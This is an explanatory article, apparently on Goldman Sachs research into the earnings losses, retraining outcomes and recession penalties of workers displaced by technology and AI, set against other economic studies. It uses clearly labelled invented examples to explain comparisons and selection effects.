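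Buying later usually means missing some years of rising prices. A $200,000 house that gains 3% a year is worth about $32,000 more after five years, and the buyer may have put down only $40,000. But the gain depends on when someone buys. The younger cohort reached 25 between 2005 and 2009, around the time of the housing crash. Someone who lost a job in 2006 and put off buying until 2012 could have done better than a friend who bought at the peak. An average over both cohorts combines these cases with people born around 1960, who reached the same ages in the 1980s and 1990s.

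People displaced early were also less likely to be married at any given age than never-displaced peers. That could mean that fewer of them ever married, that more of them divorced, or only that they married later. A two-year delay, for example, would lower the share married at 30 without changing the share who eventually marry. Wallace lists "delayed household formation" among the findings, which fits later marriage, although people can form a household without marrying.

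The marriage result has the same weakness as the 10-point result. Krolikowski points out that nearly all research on job loss and divorce uses the same kind of comparison group. People who keep a job through every recession may also be healthier or have better-off parents, and might have married sooner for those reasons. Comparing the marriages of technology-displaced workers with those of other displaced workers would remove much of the effect of these differences.

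## Age, education, retraining and recessions

Lichtenberg reports that younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative earnings losses roughly half as large as those of other technology-displaced workers over the ten years after a job loss. Workers who retrained or had spent less time in the job they lost also did better. Workers who lost their jobs in a recession did worse.

"Half as large" gives only the ratio between the two losses. If technology-displaced workers lost 10 points of earnings growth on average, and half of them were in the group with the smaller loss, that group lost about 6.7 points and the rest about 13.3. If only a quarter were in that group, the figures would be about 5.7 and 11.4. Both pairs of figures assume that Goldman measured these losses against never-displaced workers, which the press accounts do not confirm. The subgroups are also small, which adds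 to the uncertainty.

### Traits that overlap

The wording leaves open whether Mei and Rindels compared workers on one trait at a time (young with old, graduates with nongraduates, city with country) or singled out young graduates living in cities. If they took one trait at a time, readers can't multiply the results to conclude that a young graduate in a city would lose one-eighth as much as an older rural worker without a degree, because the traits overlap. Graduates tend to live in cities. Americans born in the early 1980s, who supply many of the young workers in the data, are more likely to have degrees than those born around 1960. Younger workers have also had less time to build up years with one employer.

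A trait that has no effect can seem to protect workers if it overlaps with one that does. Suppose graduates lose 5 points of earnings growth and everyone else loses 10, wherever they live. If 60% of displaced city workers and 20% of displaced rural workers have degrees, the city workers lose 7 points on average and the rural workers lose 9. Living in a city then seems to reduce the loss by more than a fifth. But education alone could make city workers' losses half as large as rural workers' only if every city worker had a degree and no rural worker did. So if Goldman looked at each trait separately and found losses half as large for workers who had it, no one trait is likely to explain the results for the other two. Something related to all three traits could still explain the results, such as the kind of work these people did before.

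### Why younger workers recovered better

Mei and Rindels attribute the smaller losses to flexibility. These workers changed occupations more readily and moved into more analytical work, which new technology tends to make more valuable. This fits Mei's suggestion in October that people with less time in the job had more transferable skills. It also fits Huckfeldt's finding that workers who moved up the ranking of occupations lost no more than those who stayed put.

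Younger workers also have more to gain from changing occupation. A course that costs $20,000 in fees and lost wages, and raises pay by $3,000 a year, pays for itself in a little under seven years, which makes it worthwhile at 28 but probably not at 60. Living in a city also helps, because a worker there can change occupation without moving house.

Older workers may lose more from any layoff, so these findings don't show that being young reduces the losses from technological displacement in particular. The invented figures below show two ways younger technology-displaced workers could lose half as much as older ones.

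| Points of earnings growth lost | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-displaced | 6 | 12 |
| Other displaced, if age matters equally in any layoff | 1 | 7 |
| Other displaced, if age matters mainly when technology is involved | 4 | 5 |

In the first case, technology adds 5 points to the loss at either age. In the second, it adds 2 points for younger workers and 7 for older ones. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to compare technology-displaced workers with people who lost jobs in stable occupations, separately for younger and older workers. The reported result compares technology-displaced workers only with each other. At least part of the age difference probably isn't specific to technology, because government surveys show that older people are less likely to be working again after any kind of job loss.

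The subgroup results matter for forecasts because AI may displace a different mix of people than earlier technologies did. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), scores 300 occupations on worker characteristics that should help people find new work. Of the 34.7 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million, or 69%, are in occupations that score above the median. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. If AI displaces more people with transferable skills than earlier technologies did, the average loss could be smaller than the one Goldman found. However, the scores don't measure how workers actually fared after losing their jobs.

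### How young workers can be hit hardest and still recover best

Mei and Rindels' colleague Elsie Peng published a note the same day that seems to contradict theirs. Fortune covered both within three hours. It wrote in the headline of *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that Generation Z was "taking the brunt" of the losses, but in its headline on the scarring study that Generation Z "isn't the most at risk".

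Peng separated jobs that AI can take over from jobs in which it mainly helps the worker. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) compares customer service representatives with interior designers. AI can do parts of both jobs, but designers have less structured tasks and often must visit sites, so AI is more likely to help them than to replace them. Peng estimated that over the previous year AI had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month through substitution and added about 9,000 by making workers more productive, a net loss of 16,000 a month. The annual loss of 192,000 jobs is about 0.1% of the American labor force, which is consistent with Peng's estimate that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point.

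Peng inferred these figures from a regression, which relates changes in the job market to each occupation's scores, rather than from a count of people who lost jobs to AI. Goldman's economists think the true loss is probably smaller, because the method misses some of the hiring to build data centers and some of the demand that higher productivity creates. Later estimates were lower. In June, Lichtenberg reported that AI-affected industries were losing about 11,000 jobs a month (*Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, 2026). In October, Briggs found that employment in the most exposed industries had run about 10,000 below its trend over three months, a gap that AI-related construction roughly filled, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026).

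Peng compares workers under 30 with those aged 31 to 50. In the occupations that AI can most easily take over, the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has widened sharply since before the pandemic. The pay gap has widened too, by about 3.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure to replacement by AI. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average occupation and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others.

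Both findings can be true because Peng asked who was losing work, while Mei and Rindels asked how people fared after losing it.

| | Younger clerks | Older clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clerks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clerks who lose their jobs | 60 | 20 |
| Loss for each displaced clerk over ten years | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss for the whole group | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |

A displaced younger clerk loses half as much as a displaced older one, but younger clerks lose more in total because three times as many of them lose their jobs.

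The two notes also cover different people. A graduate who cannot find a first job because of AI could show up in Peng's unemployment figures, but cannot be among Goldman's technology-displaced workers, because that graduate has not lost a job. This omission matters because AI seems to affect young people largely through hiring. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, whose research Lichtenberg reports, attribute the weak employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI mainly to employers hiring fewer of them.

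Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found that Canadians who left college in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the loss took around ten years to fade. Mei and Rindels found that young people who lost jobs recovered relatively well, and presented this as evidence against the fear that "the costs of AI will fall especially hard on new graduates". Their result doesn't show what happens to graduates who are never hired.

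### What retraining added

Over the decade, wages grew about 2 percentage points more for technology-displaced workers who took part in a vocational or technical program within three years of losing their jobs than for those who did not retrain. The retrained workers were also about 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Wallace reports that, according to the April note, they tended to move into more skilled roles that were less exposed to further automation. That could explain why retraining seems to have helped their job security more than their pay.

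Goldman's economists, quoted by Sor, called the wage gain modest. On a $50,000 salary, a gain of 2 percentage points is worth $1,000 a year by the tenth year. If the gain grew evenly, it would total $5,500 over the decade, which might not cover the fees and the wages lost while studying. If another spell of unemployment costs $25,000, reducing the risk of one by 10 percentage points is worth a further $2,500 on average.

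Either figure may not be an effect of the training, because people choose whether to train. In the invented example below, 300 of 600 displaced workers are unusually persistent, and they are more likely than the others to train. Their wages grow by 14% over ten years whether they train or not, and the other workers' wages grow by 8%.

| | Trained | Did not train |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent workers (14% growth) | 200 | 100 |
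| Other workers (8% growth) | 100 | 200 |
| Average growth | 12% | 10% |

The trained group comes out 2 points ahead, exactly the difference Goldman reported, although the training did nothing.

Selection can also hide a benefit of retraining. A bookkeeper who finds a good job within a month has no reason to enroll in a course, so those who enroll may be the ones having the most trouble finding work. A researcher can hold age, schooling and past pay constant, but the surveys do not record everything that affects who enrolls.

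### Trials that offered training at random

Random assignment avoids this problem. If a lottery decides who is offered training, those offered it and those not offered it should be equally persistent on average.

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, by the research firm Mathematica, reports a national trial of this kind on the federal programs that help low-income adults and displaced workers. Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at more than 200 job centers to one of three groups. The restrictions on services lasted 15 months, and anyone could look for training elsewhere.

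| What the programs offered | Enrolled in any training within 30 months |
|---|---|
| Basic services open to everyone | 34% |
| Basic services and help from staff | 41% |
| Basic services, help from staff and funding for training | 50% |

The funding for training did not significantly raise earnings. People who could get it tended to earn slightly less than the staff-help group while many of them were studying, then caught up. Over the follow-up period, the funding cost both participants and taxpayers more than it returned. Only about 40% of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it.

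Mathematica calls this evidence inconclusive, because so many people in the other groups trained anyway. Funding raised enrollment by only 9 percentage points. If funding affects earnings only by getting more people into training, then

difference between the groups = 0.09 × gain from training

If a course raised earnings by $1,000 a quarter, the groups' earnings would differ by only $90 a quarter. The smallest statistically significant overall gain from staff help in the trial was about $275 a quarter, so a $90 difference would probably have gone undetected. The trial therefore neither contradicts nor supports Goldman's 2 points.

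The results for staff help were much clearer. In surveys, job seekers who could get it earned about $7,100, or 20%, more over 30 months than those limited to basic services. Government employment records show a gain of $3,300, or 7%, over 36 months. The smaller figure is easier to believe because those who could get staff help averaged only 27 more minutes of it one-on-one, though they also went to more workshops, took more skills assessments and earned more credentials. Displaced typists may most need advice about which jobs to seek.

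The participants differed considerably from typical technology-displaced workers. About 77% had no education beyond high school, and about a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. National unemployment was around 8%, and many local programs ran out of money for training.

Trials of sector-based training have had better results. These programs work closely with employers in one industry that has good pay and local vacancies, such as health care or information technology, and prepare people for jobs there. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg (2022) reviewed several randomized trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* The programs raised earnings by between a little over a tenth and more than a third. Most of the gain came from moving people into better-paid kinds of work, which is also how Mei and Rindels explain the benefits of retraining.

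The sector-based programs interview and test applicants before admitting them. The lottery takes place after this screening, so the comparison is still fair, but the result applies only to people who pass. Many participants were young or had worked in low-paid jobs, and gave up little by changing occupations. A 55-year-old insurance underwriter might gain less from the same course.

### Retraining workers exposed to AI

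Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied workers whose jobs involve tasks that AI could do. The typical high-exposure trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks (Harvard Gazette, 2025), so they resemble many of the workers displaced by earlier office technology. Hyman and colleagues used records of 1.9 million spells of government-funded training between 2012 and 2024 to compare trainees with similar people who went to the same public programs but received only help with their job search.

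Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the later gain came from moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses that taught people to work alongside AI. In the first version of their paper, which used 1.6 million spells through 2023, Hyman and colleagues found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

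These gains are far larger than Goldman's. On a $50,000 salary, 2 points of wage growth are worth $1,000 a year, compared with $12,000 a year here. Some of the difference may come from what the studies measure. Quarterly earnings rise when more people are working as well as when they earn more per hour, while Goldman reports wages and unemployment separately. The trainees probably also started with lower earnings.

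Comparing trainees with other people who sought help is better than comparing them with everyone who did not train, because both groups wanted help. But program staff must approve funding for training and may favor applicants who would have done well anyway. Because a lottery did not decide who got training, nobody can be sure how much of the $3,000 came from the courses.

Another reason for caution is that, in the paper's first version, the gains from retraining came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers and may have been more willing to accept a new certificate in place of experience. The gains could be much smaller in a recession, when more people need retraining.

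### Losing a job in a recession

The gap between technology-displaced and other displaced workers was wider among people who lost their jobs in recessions. It was wider by about three weeks of unemployment, and by about 5 percentage points each in the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labor force (neither working nor looking for work). Wallace reports the three weeks simply as additional unemployment, but they measure only how much more a recession hurt technology-displaced workers than other displaced workers. The search times below are invented.

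| | Technology-displaced | Other displaced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job lost in good times | 20 weeks | 16 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Job lost in a recession | 31 weeks | 24 weeks | 7 weeks |

The gap widens by three weeks, as in Goldman's result, but the recession adds 11 weeks to the technology-displaced worker's search.

A simple comparison of job losses in recessions and in good times could understate the harm a recession does. Firms may close more whole departments in a recession, and the workers they dismiss would then be more capable on average.

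In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter used Social Security records to study the earnings of men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years at a larger firm. They added up the men's losses over 20 years, discounting later losses at 5% a year, so that a dollar lost ten years later counts as about 61 cents. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if they were laid off when the national unemployment rate was below 6%, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. For someone who had earned $50,000, those losses are $70,000 and $140,000.

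Davis and von Wachter's figures cover job losses of every kind, so a recession doubles the cost even for workers whose occupations are not disappearing. Goldman found that workers displaced by technology suffer a penalty on top of that. The press accounts give this penalty in weeks and risks but include no figure for earnings.

### Why routine jobs disappear in downturns

The extra penalty probably exists because employers eliminate routine jobs mostly in recessions and do not bring them back. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that almost all the routine jobs lost since the 1980s disappeared during or close to recessions. Routine employment recovered after earlier recessions but not after those of 1991, 2001 and 2009. Because these jobs did not return, total employment recovered long after output did, a pattern economists call a jobless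 recovery.

Briggs found a similar pattern in October. Lichtenberg reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs was stable during expansions but fell in steps during recessions. One of those steps came in the early 1980s, though Jaimovich and Siu found that routine employment recovered after that recession. Both findings can be right, because the number of routine jobs can return to its old level while their share of all jobs stays lower if other jobs grow faster.

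Firms may wait for a slump to install new software because they then have fewer orders to lose from the disruption. Replacing clerks with software might save a firm $150,000 but disrupt its work for a month. In a boom, that disruption could cost $200,000 in lost orders, so the firm would wait. In a slump, it might cost $50,000, and the firm would go ahead. David Mericle and Mei gave a related explanation in an October 2025 note, writing that companies use recessions to lay off workers in their less productive areas. Falling sales also put pressure on managers to cut extra costs they had tolerated in better years.

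Briggs found that employment in the 25 occupations on the October list fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose. A recession that raised unemployment by 4 points would therefore go with an extra fall of about 16%. Across industries, according to Zhao, a 1% productivity gain from technology normally raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Briggs found that this effect was 0.1 to 0.2 points larger when unemployment was already rising.

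These are correlations, so technology may not have caused every job loss. Factories employ many routine workers and suffer badly in most recessions, whether or not they are automating. The lack of a recovery is stronger evidence of technology's role, because a factory that had only lost customers would hire again once they returned.

Being laid off in a recession hurts a file clerk in two ways. The clerk has to compete with many other file clerks who lost their jobs at the same time. And when the economy improves, employers start hiring electricians again but don't bring back the filing jobs.

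Goldman expects AI to follow the same pattern. In November, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the bank expected little hiring and few layoffs to continue for another year. Skeptics quoted in the coverage think employers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. If they are right, a slump might not bring a wave of layoffs either. Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs so far have mostly looked for work in a growing economy, so their results do not yet include the recession penalty that Mei and Rindels found.

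## What studies using other kinds of data found

Goldman's study follows people who lost jobs in shrinking occupations. It provides little information about people in those occupations who kept their jobs or left before a layoff, and it cannot easily separate technology from other causes of decline. Economists have worked on these problems with job advertisements, tax records, patents, company accounts and old censuses. Most report smaller average losses than Goldman did, largely because their averages cover different groups of people.

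### Occupations that change without shrinking

Technology can make workers' skills obsolete even while employers keep hiring in their occupation. An architect who draws by hand may keep a job for years at a firm that still works that way, then lose it and find that every other firm wants someone who knows the latest design software.

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure technological change. They calculated how much the share of advertisements asking for computer or software skills rose in each occupation, and treated a larger rise as greater exposure to new technology. They then looked at how much pay people lost after being displaced from each occupation. They concluded that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after a job loss.

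Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) contains the comparison behind this figure. It uses 6,742 people who had lost a job in the previous three years and were working again. They come from the government's Displaced Worker Surveys, which Huckfeldt also used. For each additional standard deviation of exposure between 2007 and 2017, the new job paid about 3.4% less relative to the old one. The gap in relative pay between workers one standard deviation above average exposure and workers one below was therefore about 6.7%.

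Braxton and Taska also found strong evidence of downgrading. A one standard deviation increase in exposure raised the chance of moving to a lower-paying occupation by 14.6 percentage points, in a sample where about a third of people made such a move. Among the most exposed workers who changed occupation, nearly 80% went to one that had required fewer computer skills, compared with about 30% of the least exposed. The extra pay loss was about the same for people who found work within seven weeks as for those who took longer, so workers' skills had probably fallen behind while they were still employed.

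The 45% applies to the average displaced worker. Goldman's similar figure applies only to technology-displaced workers, about half of whose ten-year shortfall comes from having worked in a disrupted occupation. If technology-displaced workers were a fifth of all displaced workers and lost 10 points of earnings growth, while the rest lost 5, the average loss would be 6 points. Technology would account for 1 of those points, or 17%, even though it accounted for half of the technology-displaced workers' loss.

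Braxton and Taska attribute more of displaced workers' losses to technology than Goldman does because they look for its effects in every occupation. Software requirements increased most in occupations that included architecture, engineering, business and finance, and these increases had almost no correlation with whether an occupation's share of employment grew or shrank. Many of the people Goldman placed in its "more stable occupations" may therefore have lost pay because of technology too. If so, the 5-point gap measures the extra loss for workers from shrinking occupations but understates the total loss that technology caused displaced workers.

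The 45% estimate is less certain than the 3.4% estimate. Software requirements rose in every broad group of occupations, leaving few workers from whom to estimate what a job loss would have cost without technological change. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the period or the data. Braxton and Taska repeated the analysis for 1982 to 2000, counting words such as "software" and "spreadsheets" in job advertisements from three newspapers in New York and Boston. Among 14,010 displaced workers, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with an extra loss of only 1.3%. These advertisements are a rough guide to what employers wanted elsewhere, which would tend to make the estimate too small.

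Because the Displaced Worker Surveys look back only three years here, they can't show whether the losses last for ten.

### Counting everyone in a declining occupation

Workers can leave a declining occupation such as typing without being displaced, by retiring, being promoted or finding a better job. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) included these workers. The study used Swedish government registers to find the 1985 occupations of about 877,000 workers aged 25 to 36, then added up each person's earnings from 1986 to 2013.

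They counted an occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016. They used American figures for Swedish workers because the American list was more detailed than the Swedish categories available after 1990, which often combined small, declining occupations with larger ones. The American declines also predicted the Swedish ones well.

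Workers who started in declining occupations earned about 5% less over the 28 years than workers of the same sex, age, education, starting pay and county in other occupations. When Edin and colleagues compared people in similar kinds of occupation and industry, the difference was about 2%. For someone earning a constant $50,000 a year, those losses would total $70,000 and $28,000. Workers who started in declining occupations also spent about six months less in employment in the first comparison and two months less in the second, out of an average of 23 years in work.

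The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost 8 to 11%, much more than the average. Edin and colleagues explain this with a model in which a good typist can find decent work elsewhere fairly quickly, but a weak typist has poor prospects in other occupations and takes longer to find a job.

Their registers also help with a problem in Goldman's comparison, which is that workers in declining occupations might have earned less anyway. Men in these occupations had scored 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations lower on the Swedish military's tests of cognitive and other skills, but the gap almost disappeared among men with the same education, starting pay and other basic traits. Mei and Rindels could have made a similar check, because the National Longitudinal Surveys gave their members aptitude tests, but the press accounts do not mention one.

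Edin and colleagues also compared occupations that shrank because of technology with those that shrank for other reasons, which Goldman's study apparently does not do. In 1985, 13% of Swedish employees worked in declining occupations, and the researchers could link the decline to technology for about three-fifths of these workers. Their losses did not differ significantly from those of workers in the other declining occupations. This suggests that workers are harmed when their occupation shrinks, whatever the cause. If so, Goldman's 5 points would be a fair estimate of what workers lose when technology eliminates their occupation, but they might lose a similar amount if imports eliminated it.

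Sweden spends heavily on retraining and has strong unions that generally welcome new technology, so its workers may cope better than Americans. But Edin and colleagues report that an earlier version of their study found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though with wider margins of error.

### Patents matched to workers' tasks

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, used patents to work out when new technology reached each kind of worker. Their working paper, revised in November 2025, covers American workers from 1981 to 2016.

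The researchers used the AI model GPT-4 to sort the tasks in each occupation into routine and nonroutine ones, then compared written descriptions of those tasks with the wording of important patents. A patent for processing transactions in medical savings accounts resembles the routine work of insurance claims clerks, so it counts as labor-saving for them. Another patent, for estimating construction costs, resembles the nonroutine work of architects, so it counts as labor-augmenting, meaning that it should help architects do their jobs.

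Because firms in different industries patent at different times, Kogan and colleagues could compare clerks in an industry that was developing many such technologies with clerks of the same age and earnings history in an industry that was not. A recession that hits all clerks, or a slump that hits everyone in insurance, does not distort this comparison. Goldman classified whole occupations, so it could not make the same comparison.

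The earnings data come from Social Security records. A worker more exposed to labor-saving technology than 90% of others earned 2.2 to 2.9% less over the next five years than a worker with median exposure. The estimated losses over ten years were similar or somewhat larger, which supports Goldman's finding that the losses last.

About half of this average loss came from a small increase in the number of people who lost their jobs. The highly exposed worker's risk of losing a job rose by 1.1 percentage points, from about 17%, but for those who lost their jobs, earnings over the period typically fell by about 61%. Tax records do not show why people leave a job, so Kogan and colleagues counted workers as having lost one if they changed employers and their earnings growth was in the bottom fifth. That definition guarantees large losses, and it could include some people who quit.

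The rest of the average loss fell on people who did not meet this definition, including many who stayed with the same employer. Goldman would count many of them as never displaced, so its 10-point gap would be smaller than the gap between displaced workers and workers unaffected by technology.

Kogan and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's innovation raised the earnings of all its workers by about 2.5% over five years, apart from the direct effect on those whose tasks the new technology resembled. Some of Goldman's never-displaced workers probably benefited in this way, so part of the 10-point gap may be their gain rather than the displaced workers' loss.

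The tax records also show why researchers need to follow individuals. Average pay in the exposed occupations fell by only about 0.4% over five years, while the pay of the people who had been working in them fell much more. If the lowest-paid clerks leave an occupation, its average pay can rise even when every clerk is worse off.

### Automation at one firm or in one city

In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge (2023) used Dutch company records to study workers whose employers automated. They looked for years in which a firm's spending on automation jumped far above its usual level, then compared the firm's existing workers with workers at firms that made a similar jump several years later. Because both groups of firms eventually automated, they were probably more alike than firms that automated and firms that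 never automated.

Workers who had been with an automating firm for at least three years lost about a tenth of one year's earnings in total over five years, or roughly 2% a year. Most of the loss came from days without work, while daily pay changed little. Unemployment and other benefits offset only a small part of the loss.

With this design, researchers can tell when a worker's own employer automated, which they can't learn from occupation codes or patents. But it leaves out harm to workers at other firms. If a shipping company automates its bookings and takes customers from a rival, the rival's clerks may lose their jobs even though their employer bought no new software.

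Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced human operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American telephone network, one city at a time, which created conditions closer to an experiment. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) linked individual women's records from one census to the next and compared operators in cities that had made the change with operators in cities that had not.

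A decade later, the operators in the mechanized cities were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working. Overall employment was no lower among younger women who had not yet started work, because growth in other office jobs and in services such as restaurants made up for the lost operator jobs.

Comparing cities avoids several of the problems in Goldman's study. The women in both groups were telephone operators, so the comparison doesn't require deciding which occupations technology had disrupted. Imports could not have replaced local operators. The result also fits Goldman's argument that total employment can recover while the people who lost the original jobs remain worse off.

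The census data cannot be used to measure how much pay the operators lost, because the census did not collect data on wages until 1940. It also did not record what happened between one census and the next, so an operator could have been unemployed for three years and found a good job before the next census. And it is unclear how far the experience of young women in the 1920s, many of whom expected to stop work when they married, applies to a 50-year-old bookkeeper today.

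### Why the average losses differ

The table sets these results beside Goldman's. The percentages measure different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | Whose losses it measured | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Americans displaced from technology-disrupted occupations | Never displaced; other displaced | Earnings growth over ten years lower by nearly 10 points; by 5 points |
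| Braxton and Taska | Displaced Americans, by growth in their occupation's software requirements | Displaced from less exposed occupations | Technology accounts for 45% of the average loss |
| Edin and colleagues | All young Swedish workers in occupations that later declined | Similar workers in other occupations | 2–5% of earnings over 28 years |
| Kogan and colleagues | Americans highly exposed to labor-saving patents | Similar workers with median exposure | 2.2–2.9% of earnings over five years |
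| Bessen and colleagues | Existing workers at Dutch firms that automated | Workers at firms that automated later | About a tenth of one year's earnings, in total, over five years |
| Feigenbaum and Gross | Telephone operators in mechanized US cities | Operators in other US cities | More in lower-paying occupations or out of work after ten years |

The biggest reason the results differ is the share of people in each study who lost a job. Suppose that, of 1,000 typists, 200 are displaced over the years and lose 15% of their earnings, while the other 800 stay or leave voluntarily and lose 1%. A study of the displaced typists would find a loss of 15%, and a study of all the typists would find an average loss of 3.8%. The first figure is what a typist can expect to lose after a layoff, and the second is what a typist who still has a job can expect to lose on average from the occupation's decline.

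Edin and colleagues found smaller losses than studies of displaced workers did. Their explanation is that most of the occupations they studied declined slowly, and employers could manage much of the decline by hiring fewer people and not replacing those who retired. By 2013, only 29% of the workers in their sample were still in their 1985 occupation. Workers who had started in declining occupations were 4.5 to 11 percentage points less likely to have stayed, after allowing for differences between workers.

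The starting date also affects the size of the measured loss. Goldman measures losses from the date of the job loss, while the Swedish study measures them from 1985, before most of the decline had happened. A worker who earned as much as everyone else for 20 years and then 10% less for eight would lose only 2.9% over the 28 years.

Gentler labor markets in Sweden and the Netherlands may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it, because Kogan and colleagues also found an average loss of less than 3% among American workers.

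These small averages are therefore compatible with Goldman's larger ones. If one in four workers in an occupation were displaced and lost 10 points of earnings growth, and the rest lost nothing, the average loss for the occupation would be 2.5 points.

### Whether older and less educated workers lose more

Goldman reported that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other technology-displaced workers. The other studies give this claim mixed support.

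Braxton and Taska come closest to testing this, because they measured how much technology adds to the cost of a job loss within each age group. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to technology added about 3.2% to the losses of workers aged 25 to 44 and 3.4% to the losses of those aged 45 to 65. It added about 3.2% whether or not workers had at least two years of college. So older and less educated workers may lose more in any layoff, without technology adding more to their losses than to other workers' losses. The evidence is not conclusive, because the difference between the age groups has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and technology could still add considerably more to older workers' losses.

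Kogan and colleagues changed their view of which workers lose more from new technology. In an earlier paper, *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) concluded that the losses were larger for older workers, less educated workers, and those who earned the most relative to others in the same occupation and industry. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered these top earners' pay by 2.5%, compared with 1.3% for the average worker.

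That paper did not distinguish technology that replaces workers (labor-saving) from technology that helps them (labor-augmenting). The November 2025 revision does, and it finds that losses from labor-saving technology hardly vary with age, education or relative pay. The extra losses of older and highly paid workers come from labor-augmenting technology, which had almost no effect on workers aged 25 to 35 but reduced the earnings of workers over 35. For the top 5% of earners in an occupation and industry, high exposure meant a loss of 4.6%.

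A helpful technology can still harm the best-paid workers. Total pay in the affected jobs rose, by about 9% over ten years for highly exposed groups, but mostly because employers hired more people. New entrants who knew the technology earned more, while some experienced workers had expertise in the old tools. For example, a senior draftsman who is exceptionally good with pen and ink has more to lose from design software than a beginner.

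Labor-saving technology probably caused most of the harm to workers in the occupations Goldman classed as disrupted, since typists and file clerks did mostly routine work. If the revised results are right, the technology itself should have harmed older and younger workers about equally. The older workers in Goldman's study may have recovered more slowly for reasons that apply to any layoff.

European studies also disagree on whether older workers lose more. Bessen and colleagues found that older workers bore more of the losses when Dutch firms automated. In Sweden, people aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost about as much as people aged 25 to 36, although they retired slightly earlier.

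The Swedish study found that the lowest earners in an occupation lose most, which seems to conflict with the American finding that the highest earners do. The results probably differ because the studies measured different kinds of change. The weakest workers in a shrinking occupation have the fewest alternatives, while in a growing occupation whose tools change, the people most skilled in the old methods have the most to lose. The Swedish pattern is more relevant to Goldman's study, which concerns shrinking occupations. An average loss for typists may therefore greatly understate the loss for the worst-paid typists.

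### Search time, pay and recessions

Goldman found that technology-displaced workers took about a month longer to find a job. Braxton and Taska found no such delay for workers whose skills had become outdated. Search times for workers one standard deviation above and one standard deviation below average exposure differed by only about 0.2 weeks. They also found no delay when they included people who had not found a job by the time of the survey.

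But the same data give Goldman some support when occupations are compared by how much they shrank rather than how much they changed. When Braxton and Taska included people who were still out of work, each standard deviation of slower growth in an occupation's share of employment was associated with about 1.2 extra weeks of unemployment. This estimate is only borderline statistically significant, and it falls by half with a different list of occupations. Still, Goldman picked the occupations with the steepest declines, where the delay could be several times longer.

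However, after accounting for changing software requirements, Braxton and Taska found no clear relation between an occupation's growth or decline and how much pay its displaced workers lost in the data for 1982 to 2000, which overlap with Goldman's. Outdated skills may therefore explain more of the 3% pay cut Goldman found than a shortage of vacancies does, which would fit Mei and Rindels's explanation.

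The Dutch study differs on whether wages fall at all, attributing the losses almost entirely to time out of work. Its wage figures include people who stayed at the firm, and Dutch collective agreements may have prevented employers from offering much lower wages. Braxton and Taska found the reverse among Americans who had returned to work. Those from more exposed occupations were less likely to have lost full-time hours, so their lower earnings must have come from lower wages.

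Swedish data give some support to Goldman's finding that recessions make technological displacement worse. Edin and colleagues found that workers in declining occupations had larger yearly earnings losses during the deep recession of the early 1990s and the milder one that began in 2008. Because they did not separately study workers who had lost jobs, their result can't confirm the size of the penalty Goldman reported.

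In the Swedish data, workers from declining occupations spent about a fifth more days in state retraining programs than the average worker, but the study did not test whether the courses helped them. None of the other studies measured whether displaced workers bought homes later, saved less or were less likely to marry.

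## Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025

On October 29, 2026, Mei published a follow-up note about people who had lost jobs that AI could perhaps do. Lichtenberg reports that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 needed about one more month than other displaced workers to find new work, and that their chance of being unemployed a year after the job loss was about 10 percentage points higher. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies, which had also delayed the next job by about a month.

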